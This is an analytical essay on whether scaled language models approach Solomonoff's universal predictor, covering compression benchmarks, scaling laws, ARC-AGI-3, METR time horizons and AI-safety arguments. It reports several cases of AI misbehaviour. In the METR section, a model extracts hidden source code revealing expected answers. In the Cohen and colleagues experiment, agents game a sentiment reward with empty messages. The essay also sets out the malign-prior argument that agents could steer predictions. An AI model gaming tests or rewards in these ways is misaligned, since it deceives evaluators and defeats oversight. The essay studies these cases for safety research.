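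The small transformer was trained only on Wikipedia, and its compressed images and speech were more than twice the size of the originals. Increasing its size from 200,000 to 3.2 million parameters reduced the compressed size of Wikipedia text from 30.9% to 17.0% of the original, but increased that of speech from 146.6% to 228.2%. The Chinchilla models had more parameters and were also trained on far more varied data, so we can't separate the effects of model size and training data by comparing them with the small transformer.

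The figures for random bytes amount to a dominance test against a code that gives every byte the same probability. The three Chinchilla models needed about 1,440, 260 and 130 more bits per block than that code, so the larger models predicted patterns in noise much less. These figures are averages, whereas Zenil and colleagues looked for the worst case.

A model can compress images and speech well by detecting simple local regularities, without finding programs. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, and successive sound samples usually have similar values. M would detect these regularities too, but it would also detect any other pattern that has a short program, and ordinary images and speech hardly test that ability.

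### Counting the model's own size

The recipient of a compressed file needs the model to decompress it. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the test files were one gigabyte each. If we count the model, the compressed images take up 14,048% of their original size. Chinchilla saves about 0.1 gigabytes more than LZMA2 on each gigabyte of images, so it would have to compress about 1.4 terabytes of similar images to make up for its own size.

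Researchers disagree about whether to count a model's parameters toward the compressed size. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, count them because the recipient needs them to decode the file. *Information Compression in the AI Era* (2024) argues against counting them, based on Claude Shannon's original theory of communication. In that theory, a method that the sender and recipient agree on in advance adds nothing to the length of the message, however complicated it is.

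Both conventions are reasonable, but they measure different things. Without the parameters, the compressed size measures how well a trained model's knowledge transfers to new data. It doesn't show that the model has found a short description of the data in Kolmogorov's sense, because that description has to include the decoder, and the parameters are part of the decoder. Building the model into the universal machine would avoid counting it, but then each model would have its own M, as in Wan and Mei's proof.

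Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues looked for models small enough to compress well even when their parameters count toward the compressed size. They trained transformers of 0.8 to 40.3 megabytes on 165 gigabytes of text, images, audio or combinations of these, then tested them on a gigabyte of each kind of data from new sources. On audio, the best of these models compressed the data to 49% of its original size, compared with 54% for FLAC. A transformer that learns from scratch while compressing the file, and so adds no parameters to the compressed size, reached 51%.

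Even with their parameters counted in the compressed size, these small transformers beat the standard compressors on every kind of data included in their training. Models trained on all three kinds did almost as well on each as models trained on that kind alone. But they did not beat the standard compressors on kinds of data absent from their training.

### Full-quality audio

Delétang and colleagues reduced their speech recordings to 8 bits per sample. In *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, Long, Novack and Donahue (2026) tested Llama 2, a family of text models from Meta, on recordings with 16 or 24 bits per sample, the quality people normally store. They compared it with FLAC and with a 90-million-parameter transformer trained on audio. The table gives compressed sizes as percentages of the original, again not counting the size of the models.

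| Recordings | FLAC | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Audio transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech (LibriSpeech), 16-bit | 57.5 | 61.0 | 47.4 |
| Music (MusDB18), 16-bit | 46.5 | 65.4 | 35.5 |
| Commercial music, 24-bit | 61.3 | 93.5 | 67.6 |

In Long and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 compressed audio better than FLAC on only one of twelve datasets, a collection of spoken digits at 8 bits. When they reduced the other recordings to 8 bits, it also beat FLAC on a library of sound effects, but not on LibriSpeech, the source of Delétang and colleagues' speech recordings. The two teams divided the audio differently, which may explain why their results disagree. The disagreement shows that the earlier result depends on details of the test. Increasing Llama 2 from 7 to 13 billion parameters brought little gain and often made compression worse.

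The audio transformer beat Llama 2 on all twelve datasets despite having about one eightieth as many parameters. Training on the right kind of data mattered far more here than size, which fits the view that a network has a characteristic prior shaped by its training.

The results for 24-bit music can also be roughly compared with M. Each block that Llama 2 compressed held 1,024 samples, or 24,576 bits, and Llama 2 needed about 7,900 bits more per block than FLAC's average rate. By dominance, M trails any predictor by at most the length of that predictor's program. FLAC mostly predicts each sample from a weighted sum of earlier ones, and a bare version of this method could plausibly fit into less than 7,900 bits, or about a kilobyte. If so, M would compress these blocks better than Llama 2, even with no prior audio data. FLAC normally works on longer blocks and might do somewhat worse on ones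 this short, but the gap is large enough to allow for a considerable loss.

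## What benchmark gains and scaling laws show

Larger models didn't reliably do better on strings of digits or full-quality audio. But their loss on the kind of text they train on falls so regularly with model size that a simple formula describes it.

### The loss law

The best-known version comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 transformers, ranging from 70 million to about 16 billion parameters, and fitted the final losses with

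L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here L is the average loss per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A/N^α is the part of the loss due to limited model size, and B/D^β is the part due to limited data. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow, leaving E. The loss is calculated with natural logarithms, so its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

The constants published in 2022 were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of points in a figure and repeated the fit. The original fit had averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, which made the optimiser stop too early. The last two rows of the table show what each fit predicts for a model the size of the largest Chinchilla, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and for a model ten times larger trained on the same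 data.

| | 2022 fit | 2024 correction |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Loss at 70 billion parameters | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Loss at 700 billion parameters | 1.875 | 1.929 |

By either fit, ten times as many parameters lower the loss by about 0.045 nats, or 0.065 bits per token. That is only about 2% of the loss, but over a text of 1,000 tokens it adds up to 65 bits. With the same data, even unlimited parameters would gain only another 0.04 nats. (All of this extrapolates, since both sizes lie beyond the largest model in the fit.)

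The correction mattered more for deciding how to divide compute between model size and data. The 2022 constants implied using about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected ones imply about 20, in line with how Hoffmann and colleagues actually trained Chinchilla. The original confidence interval for this division was also far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) decoded the figure again and found an interval more than forty times wider than the original, close to the 2024 estimate.

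### Why E is not evidence of convergence to M

E is an intercept that nobody has observed, and its value depends on the shape of the fitted formula. The correction moved it by 0.124 nats, almost three times the gain from a tenfold larger model. The fit is therefore weak grounds for reading E as the loss of an ideal predictor and the falling curve as the approach to it. The usual procedure starts an optimiser from 4,500 combinations of constants and keeps only the best result. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) examines the resulting "Rashomon effect", in which quite different constants describe the same runs about equally well.

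Even an exact value of E wouldn't show what kind of predictor the networks are approaching. Suppose that in a stream of bits, every odd-numbered bit is a coin flip and every even-numbered bit copies the one 51 places earlier. A predictor that uses the whole past can reach an average loss of half a bit per symbol, but one that uses only the last ten bits can't get below one bit. If we trained ever larger models with a ten-bit window, their losses would level off at one bit, and the fitted E would reflect the limit of ten-bit predictors. For human text, nobody knows the true minimum, so we can't tell how much of E comes from real unpredictability and how much from patterns that transformers miss.

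A predictor could reach the true minimum loss without being M. On a stream of fair coin flips, a rule that always gives each outcome a probability of 1/2 has the lowest possible loss, but it can't learn to predict anything else. M would also come close to the minimum on any computable source, as would any mixture that includes that source.

The speed of the decline is more informative in principle. M's total regret can't exceed the complexity of the source, but the data term falls so slowly that its sum over training tokens would grow without limit. If a single learner's excess loss followed that term for 1.4 trillion tokens, its total regret would be about 240 billion bits, or 30 gigabytes. A process that writes human text, including the facts about the world that this involves, might well take more than 30 gigabytes to describe, so the slow decline neither supports nor contradicts an approach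 to M at present sizes.

According to Zvi's weekly newsletter *AI #196*, OpenAI published in November 2026 how its pretraining perplexity, another way of expressing this loss, has improved over time. We would expect perplexity to fall whether the networks are approaching M or improving within a bounded class.

### More attempts at the same problem

Repeated sampling draws more candidate answers from the same model. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, as the number of attempts grew up to 10,000-fold. Coverage often rose by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues, an open model from DeepSeek solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

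The model's chance of success varied widely from issue to issue. If every issue had a 15.9% chance of being solved per attempt, 20 attempts would have solved 97% of them. An issue with only a 1% chance per attempt would be solved within 250 attempts 92% of the time, so most of the 44% that remained unsolved must have had a lower chance than that. Each tenfold increase in attempts reaches solutions that are 3.3 bits less probable, the same rate as in program search.

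When a model makes many attempts at a programming problem, software tests can pick out a successful one. Without such a check, developers can use majority voting or learned scoring models, but Brown and colleagues found that these methods stop improving after several hundred samples, while coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one sample, keeps rising.

Repeated sampling doesn't change the model's next-token probabilities, so a rise in coverage can't bring the model closer to M. Coverage measures how much probability the model already gives to correct solutions.

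### Does reinforcement learning add new solutions?

Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches the model solutions it could not have produced before.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares base models with their reinforcement-trained versions across several benchmarks, model families, sizes and training algorithms. It measures pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. It finds that the trained models' reasoning paths were already present in the base models, and that for some problems training had removed the correct path.

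Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts, and training raises the rate to 90% on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2% to 45%, but the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 99% to 50%.

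The reply came in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). The paper accepts that the usual method often just shifts probability among solutions the base model can already sample, and proposes a different method. It first uses repeated sampling to find problems at or beyond the base model's limit. A teacher then gives the model guidance on those problems, and reinforcement learning consolidates what the model has learned. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families.

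The two findings are compatible. In the 2026 method, the new reasoning patterns come from the teacher, so the model gains information that its own attempts didn't contain. Whether a solution was "present" before training also depends on the number of attempts. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, so every solution is trivially present. But a solution with a probability of one in 10,000 has only a 2.5% chance of appearing in 256 attempts, so it would count as absent in most tests. Making such a solution reliable reduces the search by about 13 bits, which is a large practical gain even if the solution isn't new.

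The dispute is therefore about how training redistributes weight among solutions. A predictor that approached M would keep some weight on every short program consistent with the data. If reinforcement learning removes correct but less favoured solutions, as the 2025 paper reports, it can raise benchmark scores while making the model a worse mixture.

### Learning the rules of unfamiliar games

Most benchmarks test subjects that developers train for. ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a system can learn something new. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to try actions, work out what they do, and then plan. People can solve every game. A system that takes many unnecessary actions before solving a game gets less credit.

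When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the program that passes the game's state to the model and the model's actions to the game.

The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condense the conversation when it grows long. The model has the same parameters in both. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

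| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the Standard harness, raising reasoning effort from low to maximum more than triples the score, and the total cost falls from about $38,000 to $26,000. This is strong evidence that longer reasoning can help a model learn new rules. However, the model scores higher with no reasoning than with low effort. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness keeps.

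Memory made a larger difference than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. On the game and effort combinations solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) tested how memory affected an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older messages instead of deleting them, in a window of about the same size. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%,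 and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra show the same effect.

This fits the theorems about summarised chains of thought. Solomonoff induction conditions on the entire past, so a system that loses its past faces a different problem. The adapter is therefore the fairer test of induction alone. The Standard harness also tests whether a model can decide what is worth writing down, and only it treats different developers' models alike. The widely quoted comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for Sol mixes the two harnesses. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

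Astra's efficiency is at least as striking as its score. With the adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It tracked objects and planned moves in its own compact notation. In a third harness, which let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game, including one for a maze game that compared its predictions with what happened. Proposing a program and testing it against observations is close to guided program search, although Astra seems to work from one model of the game at a time rather than a weighted average of several.

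These results refute the strongest form of scepticism, that language models can only repeat patterns from their training data. Someone who expects models to approach M would have predicted this progress, but a bounded class that contains rules about objects, movement, keys and obstacles would be enough for these games. ARC Prize designed the games around basic knowledge that people share. It acknowledges that their mechanics are deterministic and closed-ended, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a stronger criticism, that the record scores depend heavily on optimised prompting. However, ARC Prize describes the adapter as supplying memory and no information about any game.

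### How long a task can a model complete?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of tasks AI agents can complete, where length means the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an agent has an even chance of success. METR runs each agent six times on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve of success probability against task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

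*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

METR (2026) warns that the 80% horizon is not independent confirmation of the 50% horizon. Both come from the same curve, which has only two parameters, its position and its steepness. If an agent's horizons are ten hours at 50% and two hours at 80%, doubling one doubles the other as long as the steepness stays the same. Better performance on very long tasks can even lower the estimated 80% horizon by making the curve less steep.

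The measure has also reached the limit of its existing tasks, and since May 2026 METR has marked values above 16 hours as unreliable. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered for leading models, so one or two extra successes could raise the horizon considerably. Most of those tasks were cybersecurity challenges and machine-learning problems, which developers train for directly. METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. When a check is imperfect, a stronger search finds ways to exploit its flaws as well as real solutions.

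Success also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. More attempts would therefore do little to help on the tasks it always failed.

Measurements of real work show the same unevenness. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports, from OpenAI's internal figures, that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded in 79% of cases at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for running models. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's measure greatly overstates what agents can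 do in practice. He adds that, at 80% success, the length of real tasks that agents complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. METR itself says its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and that agents do worse on messier ones.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR report, adds longer and more open-ended tasks. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving on tasks where a program can check the answer but remained weaker on tasks that need judgement. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

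These trends also don't isolate the effect of scale, because methods improve over time as well as hardware. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found, according to Newsroom America, that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, some of the recent gains may come from better methods that AI helped develop. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

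Neither position predicts a particular doubling time. Longer reasoning and better memory let a system run longer calculations, which would extend its horizon whether or not it weighs hypotheses as M does. The unevenness fits a bounded class somewhat better, but M's guarantee also allows large differences between tasks, because some tasks take much more information to describe.

### Observations that would separate the positions

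M loses at most about 60 bits in total on any deterministic sequence with a 60-bit program, however strange the rule is. To test models' data efficiency on new rules, researchers could fix a machine in advance and choose pairs of rules with equally short programs, one that resembles patterns in human text and one drawn at random, then measure a model's total loss on each as the model grows.

If larger models approach M, the total loss on the strange rule should eventually stop growing in an increasing share of cases. It may level off higher than on the familiar rule, since program lengths depend on the choice of machine. If models improve only within a class shaped by their training, the familiar rules should get easier with scale, while the total loss on many of the strange ones should keep growing with every new symbol. Hidden parity rules would be a hard test, though a model could solve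 them from few examples if it used linear algebra in its reasoning. Testing each model with and without written reasoning would show how much inference compute contributes.

The action counts in ARC-AGI-3 are the closest existing measure of how many observations a model needs to learn a rule. But they compare Astra with people, and human performance doesn't show how many observations a rule requires. People and models may both learn these games quickly because they already expect objects to move and doors to need keys.

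*Errors in rare environments.* A system with a nearly optimal average loss can still make large errors in rare environments, and ordinary benchmarks are poorly suited to finding them. If a system fails completely in one environment out of 10,000, a random sample of 100 environments will miss it 99% of the time. METR gives a related reason for not reporting a 99% horizon: measuring it would require many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

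A better test would search for the environments where a model does worst, as Zenil and colleagues did with strings of digits, and repeat the search at several model sizes and sequence lengths. If models approach M as they grow, a model's regret against any simple reference code should level off, and this should hold for more codes in larger models. If regret keeps growing for the same kinds of sequence at every size, scaling isn't widening the range of sequences that this class of models can predict well. The existing digit tests found both patterns in different models and no reliable effect of size.

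Reinforcement learning works best on coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and models have also improved most clearly in these areas. A developer could withhold a whole domain from this training, such as one family of logic games, and then measure whether models improve at it as they grow and reason for longer. Large gains would favour the view that scale brings a more general predictor, whereas gains that appear only after developers add the domain to the training would favour the view that models predict well within a bounded class of problems, which developers extend one area at a time.

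The lag on judgement tasks is weak evidence for the second outcome. Those tasks lack a precise definition of success as well as targeted training, and even a universal predictor would need examples of METR staff's preferences before it could predict which evaluations they find useful. A domain with exact rules and automatic scoring, withheld from targeted training, would avoid that problem. It would also have to be kept out of the ordinary training text as far as possible, which only the developers can arrange.

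## Safety arguments that assume an unbounded predictor

Several well-known arguments in AI safety rest on modeling an advanced AI system as M or a very similar exact Bayesian predictor. Some are arguments that such a predictor would be dangerous, and others that it would be the safest kind of system to build. If real models improve only within a bounded class, these conclusions need other support.

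### Reasoners inside short programs

In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that M is malign, meaning that agents with their own aims could shape its predictions. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument in detail.

M penalises program length but not running time, so a short program can simulate a whole universe for any length of time. Conway's Game of Life, for example, is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple local rule. Xu estimates that the rule, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and an instruction for reading certain cells would together take about 16 bytes. He puts the plausible range for a universe with intelligent inhabitants at 10 to 1,000 bytes.

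Suppose the inhabitants work out that their universe is simple and that people in other universes use M to make decisions. They could take control of the cells that a short program would probably read, and write in them what one of these people observes. A program that simulates the universe and reads the cells would then predict that person's data correctly and keep its weight in M. When an important decision depended on the next prediction, the inhabitants could change the output to suit themselves.

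A program could instead simulate our universe, but it would also have to pick out the person's data from everything else, which could take many bits. The inhabitants can concentrate on the cases where they have an advantage. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of M that suits them, and that one decision in 1,000 is important enough to influence. Ignoring all other cases would gain them a factor of 10^9 to 10^12, equivalent to 30 to 40 bits of program length. He also estimates that anyone who uses M for an important decision has observations that take at least a megabyte to describe, so describing a universe in a few hundred bytes adds little to the length of a program that fits those observations.

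Dominance means that M can badly mispredict a computable sequence only a limited number of times, which limits the damage. But a single wrong prediction could still do serious harm if, for example, it determines which program people write and run next.

### Does the argument survive a limit on computation?

Critics have raised several objections that apply even to M. One is that a program that predicts well and then turns malign seems longer than one that only predicts well. Xu replies that the program doesn't contain the switch, because the inhabitants decide on it themselves. Another objection is that civilisations with opposing aims would cancel each other out. Xu answers that a program's weight falls exponentially with its length, so a single simple universe may hold most of the influence over any given decision.

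The inhabitants may also struggle to control the cells that the shortest programs read, since many of those programs start reading before life appears. Christiano replies that the same difficulty applies to honest programs, because they too have to start reading at a particular late moment. The inhabitants' method only needs to be simple compared with other methods that predict equally well.

The objection about computation is more serious. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the inhabitants must understand M's users well enough to control them, with less computing power than it takes to use M. A reader replied that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem can differ enormously in efficiency. That is true of many problems, but it doesn't show that the inhabitants could predict a particular decision in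 another universe with little computation. Xu accepts that this could take a lot of computation if the decision depends on precise historical details.

The premise about unlimited computation is that a program's running time doesn't lower its prior probability. A truncated prior would exclude programs that simulate whole universes, and a speed prior would penalise them. If a universe takes 10^40 steps to produce a civilisation that can simulate ours, the penalty is about 133 bits, far more than the 30 to 40 bits from Xu's guesses. The honest program that simulates our whole universe is also at a disadvantage. The remaining competitors are fast, rough models of the data, which can't contain a civilisation. A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* raises a similar point by asking whether a reasoner using a speed prior would still have to simulate the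 aliens.

Some researchers think the danger remains. Xu describes an argument by Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, that a fast program can contain a slow one. For example, a program might search for a neural network and use the first adequate one it finds, because looking for a faster network would take longer. That network could use its spare computation to pursue its own aims.

A long review posted under Xu's essay goes further. The reviewer thinks the attack needs only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses stated in terms of the system's own inputs and outputs, and enough reasoning ability to study which kinds of universe contain simulators. Without running any simulation, such a system could conclude that someone is simulating it, because this would explain in few bits why it sees the world from its particular position. It might then try to please the supposed simulators.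 David Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, also thinks Solomonoff induction isn't essential to the argument.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) gives the argument some credence but has many reservations. He notes that Solomonoff induction doesn't account for running on a computer inside the world it predicts, which might leave it open to this kind of attack. A reader replied that any real system would use an approximation, and that the argument may or may not apply to it.

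The reviewer's version survives a limit on computation only if the system lets a long, speculative argument about its own position override everything else it has learned. Another commenter under Xu's essay suggested a system that doesn't act when its motives conflict. The reviewer answered that such a system would either pause all the time or, if it tolerated small conflicts, follow the simulation hypothesis anyway, because that hypothesis would explain so many more bits than its rivals. The commenter still found it hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument of this kind. The reviewer also assumes that the system weighs hypotheses much as M does. How a neural network weighs them depends on its architecture and training, so a malign M is weak evidence of a malign network.

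In *Better priors as a safety problem*, Christiano raises a broader concern that doesn't depend on M. He argues that fitting a neural network implicitly uses the wrong prior, so networks generalise in ways that people wouldn't endorse. This concern applies directly to a bounded class with its own prior, and addressing it requires measuring that prior instead of assuming it.

### Staying close to an imitator

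Developers often train a language model to imitate human text and then use reinforcement learning to increase a reward. To prevent strange behaviour, they penalise the new model for departing from the imitator. They usually measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log ratio between the new model's probability for each action it takes and the imitator's probability for the same action. If the new model always takes an action that the imitator would take with probability 1/8, the divergence is three bits.

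In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study this penalty for an ideal imitator, a Solomonoff mixture that has observed the actions of trusted people. They assume the reward is imperfect, so an agent that earns nearly the maximum reward would probably be dangerous. They prove that a fairly small KL divergence can still allow such an agent.

The proof uses an event E that has never happened and is easy to describe. For every hypothesis about how the people behave, the mixture contains another that agrees with it until E and then does whatever earns a nearly maximal reward. The past data fit both hypotheses equally well, so their relative weight depends only on the extra program length, Δ. After E, the mixture gives the reward-seeking behaviour a share of at least 2^−Δ. An agent that switches to this behaviour therefore incurs a total divergence of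 at most about Δ bits, where

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(r) + d.

U is the reward function, r is a number required to search for a good policy, and d is the length of some fixed code. If Δ is 200 bits and the agent takes a million actions, the divergence averages 0.0002 bits per action, which looks like very close imitation.

More data from the trusted people doesn't help much, because none of it shows what they would do after E. As the data accumulates, some simple events happen, so the simplest one still to come takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One reason is that some very large numbers have very short descriptions, so there is always a simple event of the form "the clock reaches this number" still to come.

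The hypotheses that switch need unlimited computation because, after E, they search through possible policies and evaluate them using the mixture itself as a model of the world. No hypothesis in a realistic bounded class could do this. A weaker result still holds in a bounded class if it contains a fast policy that earns a high reward, along with versions of its other hypotheses that switch to this policy after E. The divergence is then at most the logarithm of the weight ratio. Such a class could still contain many simple events, since specifying step one million takes only about 20 bits and specifying step one trillion takes about 40. But a network's prior might give the switching hypotheses much less weight than their length suggests, so the theorem doesn't provide a numerical bound for real models.

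Another result in the same paper needs no assumption about computation. Suppose the trusted people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1/1000 because it can't rule the action out. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people. Staying close to an approximation therefore doesn't guarantee staying close to what it approximates. This applies to any imitator that gives some probability to actions the people never take.

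### The experiment with a language model

Cohen and colleagues also tested the idea on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The agent's reward depended on how positive the student's replies were, as scored by a small sentiment model. Mixtral also served as the imitator, and the agent could diverge from it by at most 10 or 20 nats (14 or 29 bits) over the whole conversation.

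The agents learned to send empty messages. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so a long series of empty messages added up to a high score. The agents used most of their budget at the start to establish a pattern of silence. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing the pattern used very little of the budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more exchanges.

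A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that the imitator would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that teachers in real conversations would be this silent even that often. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the original Mixtral above the 20-nat agents 88.7% of the time. Lengthening the conversations without raising the total budget didn't reduce the share of empty messages, and with 20 nats the share increased. An agent's behaviour can therefore change completely even when the average divergence per token is small.

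The experiment supports the practical warning much better than it supports the theorem. Silence was a simple policy, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that its simplicity didn't come from maximising the reward, as the theorem would require. The experiment also didn't vary the amount of human data or wait for an unprecedented event. A preference for continuing repetitions, which language models clearly have, could explain the result just as well as a weighting by program length. The test requires an imitator that resembles people on ordinary text and gives some probability to odd, repetitive behaviour.

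### Imitators that ask for help

To avoid the problem, Cohen and colleagues suggest a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns it. If three hypotheses assign an action probabilities of 20%, 10% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The imitator's probabilities may add up to less than 100%, and with the remaining probability it asks a person for help.

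If the set contains the correct hypothesis, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do. Any agent that stays within a certain divergence of the imitator must then be at least as close to the people. The correct hypothesis will probably stay in the set if the threshold for keeping hypotheses is low enough compared with its prior weight. But if the people's behaviour takes 1,000 bits to describe, the threshold must be below 2^−1000. The set could then be enormous, and the agent might need to ask for help for a very long time, although the probability of asking tends to zero.

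The guarantee also requires the class to contain the correct hypothesis. M's class does for any computable behaviour, but a bounded class probably doesn't contain an exact description of real people. Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to approximate their imitator. They are reluctant to recommend a set of trained models where mistakes could be catastrophic without a strong argument that the set covers every relevant hypothesis.

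*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a related agent that has a universal prior and hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes optimising risky. The paper proves that the agent's own optimising won't trigger any given simple event before a mentor has triggered it. It leaves computable approximations to future work, so for now this guarantee also depends on the exact limit.

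### Scientist AI

Some of the same researchers also see the exact Bayesian predictor as a goal for safety. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. A world model would generate theories and give more weight to those that are shorter and fit the data better. A neural network would then answer questions by approximating the weighted average of the theories' predictions. One use would be as a guardrail that blocks another AI system's action if the estimated probability of harm is too high.

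Averaging over theories matters for safety because a single theory can miss a risk. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well and get equal weight, and one gives an action a 20% chance of causing harm while the other gives it none. The average is 10%, but a system that used only the second theory would report no risk.

Bengio and colleagues claim that the network's predictions converge to the correct probabilities as compute grows, because the training objective has a single optimum, the exact posterior (the weighting of theories given the data). The network can train on unlimited examples generated by the world model, so they expect compute to be the only limit on its accuracy.

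They also warn that, with finite compute, training may get the details of a theory wrong or never find an important theory. They compare the search to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, where the only way to be sure of finding them all is to visit every spot. Confidence intervals can help with errors of detail, but they can't be relied on to reveal a theory the search missed.

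Limited compute also changes how the system weights theories. Bengio and colleagues expect it to favour theories that take less compute to use, such as chemistry instead of quantum mechanics for large molecules. With any realistic amount of compute, the system would therefore have a bounded class of theories with its own prior. That prior might make the system safer because it penalises theories that do a lot of unnecessary computation, including those that simulate civilisations. If the malign-prior argument is right about priors based on length, approaching the exact limit could make the system less safe.

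Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a more formal version of the proposal. They assume that as training continues, the share of queries in use on which the predictor differs noticeably from the exact posterior tends to zero. They prove from this assumption that unjustified confidence becomes rare in use, but acknowledge that some overconfident answers may remain after any finite amount of training. They also assume, without proof, that a guardrail based on the exact posterior would be safe.

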